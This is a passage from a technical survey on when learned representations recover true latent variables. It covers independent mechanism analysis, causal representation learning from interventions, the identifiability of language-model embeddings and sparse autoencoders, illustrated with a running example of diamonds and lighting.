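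In Simon and colleagues' simulations with up to nine latents, invertible networks fitted the data well with or without a penalty on the IMA contrast, but recovered the latents only with the penalty. They also suggest why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed, as in the well-disentangled models among the 14,400 described earlier. The encoder's noise is independent across coordinates, which pushes the decoder towards perpendicular columns. When they replaced this noise with a more flexible distribution, a disentanglement score on the rendered scenes of 3DShapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The original score varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.30), but scores also fell on a second data set and on four other measures.

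### When the restriction is slightly wrong

IMA can fail with the two light meters. They read z₁ + z₂ and z₂, so the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees, and the true model has a contrast of 0.35. If diamond and lighting are uniform, the Darmois solution whose first coordinate is the rank of glitter has a contrast of only 0.13. If we chose the model with the lower contrast, we would therefore recover glitter instead of a true latent variable.

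If we recalibrate the second meter to read 2z₂, the true model's contrast falls to 0.11 and the false model's rises to 0.36, so we would choose the true model. Our choice therefore depends on the meter's units, which have nothing to do with how diamond and lighting behave.

Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested larger violations in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*. They mixed five latents with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers, using orthogonal weight matrices. Deeper networks violated the condition more, but the true mixing function still had a lower contrast than the Darmois solution up to about 10 to 12 layers. Penalising the contrast during training gave mean correlation coefficients close to 1 for shallow networks, and the benefit faded gradually with depth. Ordinary penalties on large weights did not help.

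This gradual decline depended on how they drew the weights. With weights from a uniform distribution, as in some earlier ICA experiments, the Darmois solutions had a lower contrast than the true mixing function at every depth tested, from two to five layers. IMA therefore tolerates moderate violations, but a random nonlinear function can be too far from the condition even with only two layers.

### Sparse effects and piecewise-affine maps

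Yujia Zheng, Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each latent affects only some of the observed variables, a restriction that does not depend on angles between columns. Among the models that fit the data, they choose one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries. Their main condition, structural sparsity, is that each latent is the only one that affects every variable in some set of observed variables. If the effects also vary enough across the data, the independent latents are identifiable element by element. Unlike DSReg, this approach does not need a representation that is already correct up to a rotation.

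The display case and the bare wall do not meet the condition. Lighting satisfies it because the wall depends only on lighting, but diamond fails because the only observed variable that depends on it is the case, which also depends on lighting. Adding a scale that weighs the contents of the case would fix this, because its reading does not depend on lighting.

*Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information* (Bohdan Kivva, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts both the mixing function and the latents. The function must be invertible, continuous and piecewise affine, so it consists of linear pieces, each with a constant added, that join at their edges. Many common neural networks compute such functions. The latents must follow a mixture of Gaussians, such as one Gaussian for shops and another for warehouses. The restriction to piecewise affine functions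 excludes the Darmois construction and the false latents of Locatello and colleagues, because these generally require curved functions.

The proof uses the fact that the density of a Gaussian mixture in any small region determines the whole mixture. Near a typical photograph, each model applies a single affine function to its latents. If the two models give the same density there, an affine map must turn one mixture into the other, so the latents are identified up to a linear map and a shift.

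Element-wise recovery is possible if the latents are independent within each component of the mixture and their variances change by different factors between two components. The night and day photographs are an example, because only the variance of lighting differs between them. The component serves as an auxiliary variable, but nobody has to record which component each photograph came from.

### Near-identifiability

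Exact theorems no longer apply if the mixing function is even slightly outside the permitted class. Nelson and colleagues allow small departures from isometry, and they make their assumption about the trained network instead of the process that generates the data. Their main theorem assumes an encoder-decoder network in which any small step in the representation changes the decoder's output by between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the length of the step. If L is zero, the decoder is a local isometry.

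The theorem also requires that the decoder be smooth and invertible, that the representations fill a convex region, and that all optimal networks give the same outputs. An autoencoder trained on squared error can meet the last requirement without reconstructing its inputs perfectly. The representations from any two optimal training runs then differ by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most

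ε = c_D · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations, and c_D depends only on the number of coordinates, D.

We can derive this by converting one network's representation into the other's, applying the first decoder and then inverting the second. Each step stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the two together do so by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Distances up to Δ therefore change by at most (2L + L²)Δ. A theorem from geometry then shows that a map that changes distances this little is close to one that preserves them exactly. The square root appears because moving a point sideways by a small amount changes some distances only by about the square of that amount.

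The bound is very loose. For three coordinates, c_D is about 18.8, so a decoder that distorts distances by 1 per cent gives a bound of 2.7Δ, which is useless because no two representations are more than Δ apart. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of Δ would require a distortion of about 0.0014 per cent. The theorem gives a reason why reducing distortion should make training runs agree, but it does not predict how well ordinary networks will agree. In an experiment on handwritten digits, pairs of small autoencoders did agree better when their decoders distorted distances less.

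ICA can remove most of the remaining rotation. The least Gaussian directions rotate with the representation, so ICA finds nearly the same coordinates in both networks, up to order and sign. The error becomes at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ are constants. This works even if the coordinates are not independent, but ICA's search must have a clear optimum, and it has none if the representation is Gaussian.

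This result establishes only statistical identifiability. To recover the true latents, Nelson and colleagues further assume that the true mixing function is also nearly isometric, that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The true mixing function can then replace one of the two decoders in the proof, so the learned representation is close to the true latents, again up to order and sign after ICA.

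### Benchmarks and cell images

Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image data sets and applied ICA to their representations. The table compares the modularity of the results with that of two variational autoencoders and of QLAE, a model whose coordinates can take only a limited set of values. Modularity is 1 if every learned coordinate contains information about only one true factor.

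| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, simple rendered scenes | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, a rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, a rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robotic arm | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

On average, ICA raised the autoencoder's score from 0.39 to about 0.64, above both variational autoencoders but below QLAE. The improvement was large on rendered images but negligible on real photographs. The researchers also used the true factors to decide when to stop training and how strongly to apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with good settings, and someone without labels should not expect to match them.

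The second application was to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Images from different experimental plates differ for technical reasons unrelated to biology. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from untreated cells, and tested them on plates not used in training. They measured success as the probability that the classifier ranks a random image of cells with the disrupted gene above a random image of untreated cells. Guessing would score 0.5.

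Across six genes, the average was 0.690 with the original representation and 0.717 after making its dimensions uncorrelated with unit variance. Adding the ICA rotation raised the average to 0.733, while adding a random rotation instead lowered it to 0.703. The gain from ICA was largest for EIF3H, from 0.724 to 0.749, and smallest for PLK1, from 0.811 to 0.815.

The random rotation is a useful control because it preserves exactly the same information as the ICA rotation, so the difference must come from the choice of coordinates. That choice matters to these classifiers because they split the data on one coordinate at a time. ICA also made the useful information more concentrated. After ICA, the top quarter of coordinates predicted the disruption 39 per cent better than the rest, compared with 16 per cent in the original representation. But nobody knows the true latents of these cells, so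 the experiment cannot show that any coordinate matches one of them.

### Can the data confirm a restriction?

A model can fit the data perfectly even if the true mixing function violates the restriction. Suppose g meets the restriction, but the true mixing function is g∘f⁻¹, which does not. A method that considers only permitted functions will find g, fit every photograph perfectly and recover the wrong latents, and more data will not reveal the error.

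We can sometimes use the data to refute a restriction. No flat map of the Earth preserves all distances, and for the same reason, no local isometry fits photographs that form a surface curved like a sphere. So if even the best isometric model fits badly, we can reject the assumption of local isometry. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on distances is hard to test, even when we can examine the decoder of a trained network.

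The main argument for these restrictions is that real mixing functions are not arbitrary. Different objects often affect different parts of an image, and some simple families of images, such as cartoon faces with moving features, are approximately isometric. The contrived mixing functions behind the impossibility theorem seem much less likely. The results with random networks and rendered images suggest that an approximately correct restriction can be enough.

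The argument against relying on these restrictions is that a physically regular system need not satisfy a particular mathematical condition. The recalibrated meter and the close-up of the display case show that whether the columns are perpendicular depends on the instrument and the camera's position as well as on the room. Structural sparsity depends on whether someone installed a scale. The negligible improvement on photographs of the robotic arm is another reason for caution, although that experiment does not show which assumption failed.

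Agreement between training runs cannot show whether the learned coordinates match the true latent variables. In Nelson and colleagues' main theorem, agreement follows from properties of the networks, whether or not the world's mixing function is nearly isometric. Weight decay and other common training techniques encourage agreement by pushing networks towards isometry. A more direct test is to add a diamond to the room, leave the lamp alone and see which coordinates change.

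## Interventions and causal variables

An intervention changes the mechanism that sets one latent variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, as when someone adds diamonds to the room but leaves the lamp alone. Interventions matter most when the latents affect one another. Many of the theorems so far require the latents to be independent, at least within each context, and a jeweller who buys brighter lamps whenever she has more diamonds violates that requirement. Causal representation learning studies how to recover such latents and the pattern of their effects on each other.

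### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each latent variable,

zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, ηᵢ),

where the parents are the latents that directly affect zᵢ, and the noise terms η₁, …, ηₙ are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to every latent it affects, and the arrows never form a loop. In the jeweller's room, let

z₁ = η₁ and z₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8η₂,

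with standard Gaussian noise. The graph is a single arrow from diamond to lighting. Both latents have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

The joint density is a product of one factor per mechanism, here p₁(z₁) · p₂(z₂ | z₁). An intervention replaces one or more factors and keeps the rest. It is perfect if the new mechanism does not depend on the variable's parents, as when an experimenter sets the lamp at random. It is imperfect, or soft, if the new mechanism still depends on them, as when the jeweller switches to stronger bulbs and z₂ becomes 1 + 0.6z₁ + 0.8η₂. If the experimenter instead draws z₁, the amount of diamond, from a Gaussian with mean 2, the jeweller still chooses her lamps as before, so the average lighting rises to 1.2.

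### The spurious ICA solution

Causally related latents are harder to recover because a model can always use their noise terms as latents instead. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ determine the latents z₁ and z₂, which in turn determine the photograph. Combining these two steps into a single mixing function gives a model whose latents are η₁ and η₂. This model explains every photograph as well as the true model does, and its latents are independent, as ICA requires. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) call this the spurious ICA solution. Without further information, a learner cannot reliably recover even the noise terms, because nonlinear ICA is not identifiable.

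In the jeweller's room, the spurious solution has the right diamond variable, since η₁ = z₁. Its other latent, (z₂ − 0.6z₁)/0.8, measures how much brighter the lamp is than expected from the amount of diamond. The error is more serious if the lighting affects the amount of diamond instead, for instance because shopkeepers put more diamonds in well-lit cases. The false diamond variable is then (z₁ − 0.6z₂)/0.8, which measures how much more diamond there is than expected from the lighting, and a program could increase it by dimming the lamp.

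Even if we could observe both latents directly, we could not tell from observational data which one causes the other, because with Gaussian noise, z₁ = 0.6z₂ + 0.8η₁ gives the same joint distribution as the jeweller's equations.

### What interventions can identify

Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing function and do not restrict the causal mechanisms to a particular form, such as linear. They assume that the number of latents is known, that every combination of latent values can occur, and that effects along different causal paths never cancel exactly (faithfulness). They aim to recover each latent up to an invertible function of its own, in unknown order, and the causal graph up to the same reordering. They prove that interventional data cannot identify them more precisely, because for any intervention on the true latents, a reordered and rescaled model has an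 intervention on equally many of its own latents that produces the same observed data.

We can measure the strength of a causal effect in a way that does not depend on the signs or units of the learned coordinates. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the affected latent responds to an independent copy of its cause. For the jeweller's diamonds and lamps, this divergence is −½ log(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.22.

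### Two latents and three data sets

For two latents, their theorem requires photographs of ordinary rooms and, for each latent, one data set collected under a perfect intervention on it. The learner knows which data set shows the ordinary rooms, but not which latent was intervened on in each of the other two.

Suppose for now that the learned model, with latents ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, matches the experiments to the right latents. We divide a photograph's density in the diamond experiment by its density in ordinary rooms. The lighting mechanism and the stretching factor of the mixing function are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving p̃₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁), where the tilde marks the new mechanism. When the experiment moves the mean of z₁ from 0 to 2, the logarithm of this ratio is 2z₁ − 2, so a photograph that is equally common in both data sets must show a room with z₁ = 1. In the learned model, the same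 ratio depends only on ẑ₁. The theorem requires the ratio to be strictly increasing or decreasing in z₁, so z₁ is a function of ẑ₁ alone.

In the lamp experiment, the intervention is perfect, so lighting is independent of diamond in both models. The distributions of z₂ and ẑ₂ therefore do not change with the amount of diamond. An invertible map from one variable to the other must match percentiles, in the same or reverse order, so it cannot change with the amount of diamond either. This makes z₂ a function of ẑ₂ alone.

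The learned model might also have the experiments swapped, so that the lamp experiment changes ẑ₁ and the diamond experiment changes ẑ₂. By the same division as before, the ratio r = p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁) would then depend only on ẑ₁. Because ẑ₁ causes ẑ₂, the diamond experiment would change ẑ₂ without changing the distribution of ẑ₁, or therefore of r. But r depends on the amount of diamond, which the experiment changes. The theorem rules out the swap with a genericity condition, which requires r to have different distributions in ordinary rooms and in the diamond experiment.

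The condition fails only by coincidence. Suppose the lamp experiment draws z₂ from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 0.64. The two distributions of r are the same only if m is exactly 0.6, halfway between the average lighting in ordinary rooms (0) and in the diamond experiment (1.2).

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on 50 random linear Gaussian systems with two latents, two observed variables and 200,000 observations per data set. They fitted four models to each system, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect arrow and correct or incorrect labels for the experiments. The model with both correct usually had the highest likelihood on new data, and only that model had mean correlation coefficients close to 1. The systems do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the ratio r does not vary with the lighting at one amount of diamond, but this did not visibly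 worsen the results.

### Any number of latents

A model with n latents can match the experiments to the wrong latents in n! − 1 ways, or 3,628,799 ways when n = 10. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per latent is still enough under suitable genericity conditions, but the result they prove uses two per latent.

The two interventions on a latent must give it different distributions, such as Gaussians with means 1 and 2. Dividing the density of a photograph in one data set by its density in the other cancels every mechanism except the one that changed. Since both interventions are perfect, the remaining ratio depends on zᵢ alone, and no genericity condition is needed. The ratio must again be strictly increasing or decreasing. Two centred Gaussians with different variances do not satisfy this, because their ratio is the same for z and −z. Independence relations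 determine the arrows. If the learned graph lacked a true arrow, it would imply an independence that does not hold in the experiments on the cause, because faithfulness rules out exact cancellation.

For ten latents, the theorem requires 20 data sets, none of which has to come from ordinary rooms. If the conjecture is true, 11 would be enough, including one from ordinary rooms. The variability condition for independent latents required 21 contexts, so allowing causal relations does not increase the number. But each of the 20 data sets needs a controlled experiment, while a change in the weather could supply one of the 21 contexts.

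The learner must also know which data sets form a pair, for example because they come from the same equipment at two settings. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that knowing which single-latent interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the latents. "Unknown targets" therefore means little more here than that the latents are unlabeled. *Concept Modulation Models* cites later work by Varici and colleagues on general causal models that does not require the pairs to be known.

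Without pairs, the direction of an arrow can be ambiguous. If the diamond and the lighting become independent in an experiment, someone may have intervened on the lighting, if the diamond normally affects it, or on the diamond, if the lighting normally affects it. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows that independences among the observed variables can still reveal the latent graph, except for the direction of certain isolated arrows. The result requires data without interventions, data from one perfect intervention on each latent, and conditions on the graph, but the number of latents need not be known. It identifies only the graph, not the latents themselves.

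### Why imperfect interventions fail

When the jeweller installs stronger bulbs, the true model fits the new photographs by changing the lighting mechanism. The spurious ICA solution fits them by raising the mean of η₂ from 0 to 1.25. Both models change one mechanism, so neither is simpler, and more experiments of this kind would not help tell them apart. If an experimenter instead sets the lamp at random, η₂ = (z₂ − 0.6z₁)/0.8 is no longer independent of diamond, and a model without causal arrows between its latents cannot explain that by changing only one latent.

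This is a practical problem because many real interventions are imperfect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of Perturb-Seq, which measures the activity of many genes in single cells after a targeted change to one gene. Some versions disable the gene, while others only lower or raise its activity. The latent variable of interest may also be a programme of many genes acting together, which a change to one gene may not control.

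### Trading assumptions for data

Other theorems from the same period assume more about the mixing function or the causal model, or require more informative data. Von Kügelgen et al. compare their results with those of Squires et al. (2023), Varici et al. (2023), Ahuja et al. (2023), Buchholz et al. (2023) and Brehmer et al. (2022). All the results in the table recover the individual latents.

| Theorem | Mixing function | Causal model | Data |
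|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per latent |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per latent |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One perfect intervention per latent, which fixes its value |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function | Linear Gaussian | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per latent |
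| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Any smooth invertible function | Any, if generic | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per latent |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth invertible function | Any | Two perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function | Any | Before-and-after pairs, with perfect interventions on every latent |

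Brehmer and colleagues use photographs of the same room before and after a random intervention. In each pair, the noise terms of the latents that the intervention did not target keep their values. The learner does not need to know which latent changed, or to sort the pairs by type of experiment. But pairs are harder to collect. For example, a biologist who must destroy a cell to measure it cannot measure it again after an intervention.

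### Imperfect and simultaneous interventions

Ng and colleagues allow interventions that are imperfect, affect several latents at once and have unknown targets, but they restrict the causal model. In their main theorem, each latent is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise.

This restriction reveals the direction of the arrows. If lighting affects no other latent, the log-density contains z₂ only in the term −(z₂ − f(z₁))²/(2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Its second derivative with respect to z₂ is the constant −1/σ², so differentiating again with respect to any latent gives zero. For a latent that affects others nonlinearly, the corresponding third derivatives can be non-zero. An earlier method used only second derivatives, which do not distinguish cause from effect, so it could find which latents were linked but not the direction of every arrow.

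The theorem recovers the whole graph, but each latent may remain mixed with its "surrounding parents", the parents that also directly affect all of its children. In the jeweller's room, diamond has no parents, so it gets its own coordinate, while lighting may stay mixed with diamond. If lighting affects diamond instead, and diamond affects no other latent, diamond may stay mixed with lighting. Diamond would be separate again if it affected another latent that lighting did not directly affect, such as the thickness of the glass in the display case.

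This generality requires many environments. Counting the derivatives that must vary independently gives at least 48 environments for ten latents in a single causal chain, and at least 240 if each latent affects all the later ones.

Intervening on several latents at once can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies linear mixing and linear causal models, with interventions that hold several latents at fixed values. For any two latents, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. Five environments are enough for ten latents, because there are ten ways to choose two of the five, and each latent can be fixed in a different pair. Each environment then fixes four latents. Four environments could distinguish only six latents in this way.

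For ten latents, the theorem of Lee and colleagues uses six environments, including the ordinary one, compared with 11 for the theorem of Squires and colleagues. For a thousand latents, the numbers are 14 and 1,001. Their model also includes two noise settings in each environment, and the ratio of the noise scales must differ from latent to latent. Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues recover the graph, the latents up to order and scale, and the unknown targets, with error bounds for finite samples. No comparable theorem covers photographs, whose mixing function is not linear.

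### Causal abstractions

Sometimes nobody can change each variable separately. Suppose the diamonds and lamps in a shop change only when the owner refits the whole display. We cannot learn from the refits how to divide the display into diamonds and lighting, but we may still be able to identify the display as a single variable that affects, for example, the number of customers in the room.

In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) study this problem with before-and-after pairs and perfect interventions on arbitrary groups of latents. A causal abstraction is a coarser causal model that merges groups of latents into single variables and preserves the arrows between groups. In their definition, each coarse variable has the distribution of a sum of functions of the latents in its group. The true model is identifiable up to an abstraction if every model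 that fits the data has that abstraction. The groups of latents that the interventions can target determine how coarse the abstraction must be.

A coarse variable can be what we want. For example, a diamond maximizer can use the total amount of diamond in a shop and doesn't need a separate variable for each display case. But an abstraction that merges the diamonds with the lamps is useless for this purpose, as is a block that contains both.

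### Invariances that need not be causal

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many of these theorems do not depend on causality as such. An intervention on the lamp leaves the distribution of diamond unchanged. If an encoder's first coordinate must have the same distribution in both data sets and retain all the information about whatever stayed the same, it has to be a function of diamond. The argument is similar for before-and-after pairs, except that the values themselves stay the same, not just their distribution.

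The general theorem identifies each unchanged group of latents as a block, and it implies 30 earlier results. It does not, in general, identify the latents that changed. So to find the diamond this way, we should vary everything except the diamond.

A simulation showed that the changes to the latent variables need not be causal interventions. It used a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and replaced z₂ with random values, while z₃ continued to depend on the original values. This is not a valid intervention on z₂ because it removes the effect of z₂ on z₃, but it leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged. A standard method recovered z₁ and z₃ as a block, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for z₂. Recovering the causal graph still requires causal assumptions.

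The theorem relies on the condition that no function involving a changed latent has the same invariance. Suppose an experimenter sets the lamp at random in two data sets, from Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. Diamond has the same distribution in both data sets, but so does z₁ + (z₂ − ½)². An encoder that outputs this quantity and z₂ loses no information about the room, yet its first coordinate is not diamond. The condition must therefore exclude this pair of data sets.

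Yao and colleagues also show that the latents can be recovered from one imperfect intervention per latent. This result is consistent with the bulb example. The spurious ICA solution fits the bulb data perfectly, so the latents cannot be identified from those data, and the result's condition must exclude that case too.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly treats identifiability as a claim about which structure can be recovered, not about which entities exist. A theorem based on invariance shows that whatever stayed the same can be recovered, and this is the amount of diamond only if the experiment was designed to keep that amount constant.

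### A perfect intervention on the amount of diamond

To intervene perfectly on diamond, an experimenter would have to set the amount in each room at random, regardless of the owner's wealth, the type of building or anything else that normally affects it. Some warehouses would receive large amounts of diamond and some jewellers would receive none, because the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that every combination of latent values can occur. The experimenter would then repeat this with a second distribution of amounts.

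The other mechanisms must stay the same. The jeweller may respond to a large delivery of diamonds by buying lamps, because lighting normally depends on the diamonds, but the experimenter must not bring lamps along. If every delivery also includes a velvet stand, the intervention changes two latents at once, and the learned coordinate may track stands as well as diamonds. Researchers have tested these methods in a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a computer can set each lamp separately, but nobody has such control over the contents of shops.

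The theorem also requires two interventions on every other latent, including the furniture and the camera angle, so a scene with a thousand latents requires 2,000 data sets. At the level of atoms, intervening on diamond alone is impossible, because changing the amount of diamond means moving or rebonding many carbon atoms. Such a change can be a perfect intervention only in a coarser description that includes the amount of diamond as a variable.

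Such an experiment has an advantage over recording the time of day or the type of building. The experimenters know they changed the diamonds, so once they have separated the latents as the theorem allows, they also know which coordinate is the diamond variable. If they know which data set had more diamond on average, they know the coordinate's sign as well.

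## What separately trained networks have in common

Most of the theorems so far assume a process that generates the data and concern whether a learner recovers its latent variables. For an ordinary trained network, such as a language model, nobody knows that process. We can still ask whether two networks that make the same predictions must represent their inputs in the same way, which is a question of statistical identifiability. For most language models, the representations must be the same up to an invertible matrix if the predictions are exactly equal, but they can be completely different if the predictions are only nearly equal.

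### Equal predictions and linear agreement

A language model reads a text x and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network turns x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, the embedding, and stores another vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y. (In this section, g is not a mixing function.) The probabilities depend only on the dot products of these vectors:

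p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof that the probabilities determine f up to an invertible matrix. For two tokens a and b, the denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. We choose M pairs and write the differences between unembeddings as the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

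f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x),

with the same matrix for every text x.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 tokens whose unembeddings differ in M independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Language models can easily meet it, since even the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only 768-dimensional embeddings. A classifier with ten classes and 64-dimensional embeddings cannot, because it would need at least 65 classes.

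The predictions alone can't remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose two models read descriptions of rooms and predict the next word, which is always "sparkling", "bright" or "plain". The log-odds of "sparkling" against "plain" equal z₁, the amount of diamond, and the log-odds of "bright" against "plain" equal z₂, the lighting. The first model has the embedding (z₁, z₂) and the unembedding differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second has the embedding (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) and the unembedding differences (½, ½) and (½, −½). Both models give the same next-word probabilities for every text.

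The argument resembles the proof for generalized contrastive learning, but it involves no true latents or mixing function, so it compares models only with each other. If the log-odds in the example depended on a curved function of diamond and lighting, every model with the same predictions would contain that function but need not contain the amount of diamond.

Roeder and colleagues tested the agreement on four published versions of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if each representation is an invertible linear function of the other. The last hidden layers, to which the theorem applies, agreed much more closely than three earlier layers did. In a separate experiment with small image networks, agreement increased with training time,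 the amount of data and network size.

### All or none

The four versions of GPT-2 have embeddings of different lengths, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models with embeddings of unequal length, without requiring the diversity condition.

The main complication is that part of an embedding may have no effect on the predictions. We could add a third coordinate, w(x), to the room model's embedding and give every token's unembedding the same third coordinate. The added term then cancels in every ratio of probabilities, so w can be any function of the text. Marconato and colleagues remove such parts by projecting the embeddings and unembeddings onto the directions that matter for the dot products. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when the remaining parts have the same number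 of dimensions and invertible matrices convert one model's parts into the other's. If a model stores the amount of diamond only in a part that does not affect its predictions, another model can make the same predictions without storing it.

They use this theorem to study a well-known regularity of language models. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the effective part of the unembeddings, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of the first pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the second pair, whatever text comes before. This condition depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it holds in every model with the same predictions or in none of them.

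A similar result covers linear probes. Suppose x describes a room, and we append the question "Does the room contain diamonds?" The embedding of the longer text determines the model's odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". A model represents the question linearly if the relevant part of this embedding is a linear function of f(x), plus a constant. A linear probe can then predict the model's answer from f(x) alone, though that answer may be wrong about the room. If one model represents the question linearly, and this property involves only the effective parts, then every model with the same predictions does too.

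These results require the models to share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions. Two models that fitted the distribution of real text perfectly would make the same predictions, but the formula gives every text a positive probability and some texts presumably never occur, so no model of this form can fit perfectly. Marconato and colleagues also note that published plots of whole embeddings show parallel differences more often than the theorem requires, because the theorem allows arbitrary variation in the ineffective parts, which could have hidden them. Something else about the architecture or training must make real networks more regular.

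### When predictions are only nearly equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that linear agreement between two models' representations can fail completely even when their predictions are almost equal. They measure the gap between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probability over outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first model.

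Their construction is easiest to picture for a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings. We place the unembeddings of the labels around a circle of radius ρ, and the embedding of each image close to the direction of its own label. In a second model, we put the labels in a different order around the circle and move the image embeddings with them. Both models still give every image the right label. As ρ grows, the probability each model assigns to that label approaches one, so the KL divergence between the models approaches zero. The embeddings do not change with ρ, and for a suitable reordering no linear map converts one model's embeddings into the other's. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

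The proof of linear agreement fails because it treats all tokens equally. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log-odds for that token differ by 6.9. That is a large error in one of the M equations, but it adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence. In most contexts only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of the equations concern tokens that hardly affect the divergence.

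Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. These runs show that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. However, their predictions were far from equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so they do not show that training produces networks with nearly equal predictions and different representations.

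Two networks are guaranteed to have similar representations if their outputs are close enough under a stricter measure. This measure compares how the log-probabilities of the labels vary from input to input, on a scale that gives unlikely labels as much influence as likely ones. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of M-dimensional representations, which lies between 0 and 1, is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 runs had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to explain this pattern.

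All these theorems concern the last hidden layer. The closest result for inner layers is the theorem on nearly isometric networks described earlier, which relies on assumptions about the networks' geometry instead of their predictions.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Even if the representations of two networks match perfectly up to a linear transformation, the individual features are still mixed together. Linear ICA could separate at most as many features as the representation has dimensions, and many researchers suspect that language models store far more. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and a network's activations (the numbers in one of its layers) are a sum of the few directions that matter for the current input.

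A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a code of K numbers, s₁, …, s_K, most of which are zero. A decoder then reconstructs the activations as

â = s₁d₁ + … + s_K d_K + c,

where the dictionary d₁, …, d_K contains one direction for each feature and c is a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code, for example λ(s₁ + … + s_K). TopK versions have no such penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in the code. K is usually much larger than the number of dimensions.

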